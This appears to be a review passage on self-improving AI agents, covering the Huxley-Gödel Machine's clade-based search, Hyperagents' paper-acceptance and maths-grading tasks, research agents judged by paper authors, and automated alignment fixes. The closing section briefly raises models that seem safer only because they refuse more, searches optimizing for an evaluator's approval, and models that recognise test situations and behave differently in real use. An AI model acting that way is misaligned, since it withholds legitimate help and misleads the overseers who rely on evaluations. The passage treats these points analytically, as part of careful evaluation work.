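When an agent rewrites its own code, the new version writes the next one. The search therefore has to select agents that are good at producing better agents, an ability that a coding test measures only indirectly.

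Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied this problem with an evolutionary search. Their system keeps a tree of agents, picks one, has it modify its own code, and adds the result as a child. Two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, favour parents with high scores on programming tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead estimates an agent's clade-metaproductivity, which is the expected quality of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants. If the search can identify the best one, this is

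$$\text{CMP}(a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right],$$

where $C(a)$ is the clade of agent $a$ and $U$ is an agent's average success rate. Nobody knows the future descendants, so the system uses the results it has:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tasks solved by the clade so far}}{\text{tasks attempted by the clade so far}}.$$

For example, suppose agent A has solved 6 of 10 tasks and its descendants 12 of 40, while agent B has solved 4 of 10 and its descendants 22 of 40. A itself scores higher than B, but A's clade has a success rate of 36%, compared with 52% for B's.

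The system draws a random plausible success rate for each clade and expands the agent with the highest draw, so it sometimes picks an agent with a lower estimate. The draws vary more for clades with less evidence. In the example, B's draw would be higher than A's about 95% of the time. If the draws used only each agent's own ten tasks, A's would be higher about 80% of the time. As the budget runs out, the system makes the draws less random.

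To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared it with the best score that each agent's descendants reached. The table gives the correlations on 60 SWE-bench tasks and on Polyglot, another set of coding problems. In the weighted correlations, agents count more if their estimates rest on more evaluations.

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
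| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The new measure does better in every column, though only slightly in the unweighted SWE-bench column. It has an advantage because it uses results from some of the agent's descendants, while the other two systems use only the agent's own score. Wang and colleagues removed the branch that contained the best descendant so that the measure couldn't include the answer. For an agent without children, the measure is the agent's own score, so it can't identify a promising new agent any better than the other two systems can.

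Noise also lowers correlations, so the low correlations for the older systems don't prove that good programmers make poor self-improvers. If an agent's true success rate had a correlation of 0.6 with its descendants' best result, and half the variance in measured scores were noise, the measured correlation would be only 0.42. Pooling a clade's results reduces this noise, which may explain part of the improvement.

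The final scores on the 60 tasks were 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA, all starting from 40%. Adjacent scores differ by only two tasks. With the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on the full benchmark, one run on 60 tasks would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so this ranking is weak evidence. The difference in computation is clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a later result of 78.3% on the same 60 tasks, but with a different language model, so the increase may not come from a better search.

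A larger search on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the winning agent on 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so much of the gain carried over. The human-designed SWE-agent solved 39.6% with the same model, only one task fewer, so the result supports a claim of equal performance better than a claim of superiority.

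The evolved agents in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* also improved on benchmarks that shared no tasks with the selection set, although later agents weren't always better than earlier ones.

### Predicting what human reviewers decide

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to tasks other than coding. The system is also evolutionary. It keeps an archive of agents, chooses parents that score well and have few working children, and lets each agent rewrite both how it does the task and how it makes improvements.

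One task was to read an AI paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. People had already done the hard part of the evaluation, so the search could reuse their decisions with almost no extra work. After 100 iterations, the new system's median test accuracy over five runs was 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 75%. An existing reviewer agent got 63%, which lies inside that interval. The earlier system, after people had adapted it to these tasks, got 59%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from the new system.

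The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the rise from 0% to 71% came from learning how to submit an answer. A better baseline is 50%, which an agent would get by accepting every paper if half had been accepted. The system's notes imply such a balance, since they describe an agent that recognized 38% of accepted papers and 88% of rejected ones, and its 63% accuracy is the average of the two.

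The notes also show that the judgements were unstable. One version accepted 53% of papers and was right 61% of the time. Two generations later, another accepted 94% and was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The agent had recorded the problem and planned to make the next version reject borderline papers.

A 71% accurate reviewer could help as a first filter for a search that writes papers. If it is equally accurate on good and bad papers, and one paper in ten deserves acceptance, only about 21% of the papers it accepts would be good, though that is twice the original share. Its accuracy would probably fall if the search optimized for its approval. Zhang and colleagues say the task tests agreement with human decisions, not the quality of a review. An agent that predicted every decision correctly would also reproduce the reviewers' mistakes.

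They also tested whether the learned way of making improvements helped on a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. In 50 iterations, agents from the earlier runs produced a grader with 63% accuracy, while the original agent's median was zero. The zero again came from the wrong format, so the test partly measured which agents could fix the format. With 200 iterations and freedom to keep rewriting itself, the original agent reached 61%, compared with 64% for the transferred agents, a difference that could be chance.

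When the system started from an existing grader, which avoids the format problem, it raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The average size of the grading errors hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175, so the new grader was exactly right more often but may have made larger mistakes when it was wrong.

### Can agents answer an open research question?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study tested research agents, not evolutionary search.

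Working code was evidently not enough. An agent can run every experiment correctly and still compare the wrong things or draw a conclusion its results don't support. An automatic evaluator can check whether the code runs, but someone who knows the question has to decide whether the experiment answers it. The original authors were well placed to judge this, though they may have been harder on answers that differed from their own.

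Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate reliably. If agents succeeded at half of such projects, they would still fail at both one time in four. Repeating the test hundreds of times would take a lot of expert time because an expert has to review every result, and expert review couldn't supply the verdicts for a search that requires thousands of them.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers have a much better record on more specific problems. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) report that these agents mitigated all ten of the failures in model behaviour that they targeted. This success rate isn't comparable to the zero out of two, because the standards were so different. An agent can mitigate a known failure by making a model misbehave less often, but to satisfy a paper's authors it has to answer their question convincingly.

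How far a measured drop in failures can be trusted depends on how many fixes the agents tried and whether the final measurement used new tests. If a model fails on 10% of prompts and an agent tests 50 useless fixes, each on its own random sample of 200 prompts, the best-scoring fix will appear, by chance, to cut the failure rate to about 5%.

Retesting the chosen fix on new prompts would expose that error, but prompts of the same kind wouldn't show whether the fix works in other situations. The model might still fail in another language, in a longer conversation or when it can use tools. It might also fail less often only because it refuses more requests, so the evaluator would have to measure how useful the model is on ordinary requests too. If training taught the model to recognize the test situation, even a large drop in failures on unseen prompts could disappear in real use.
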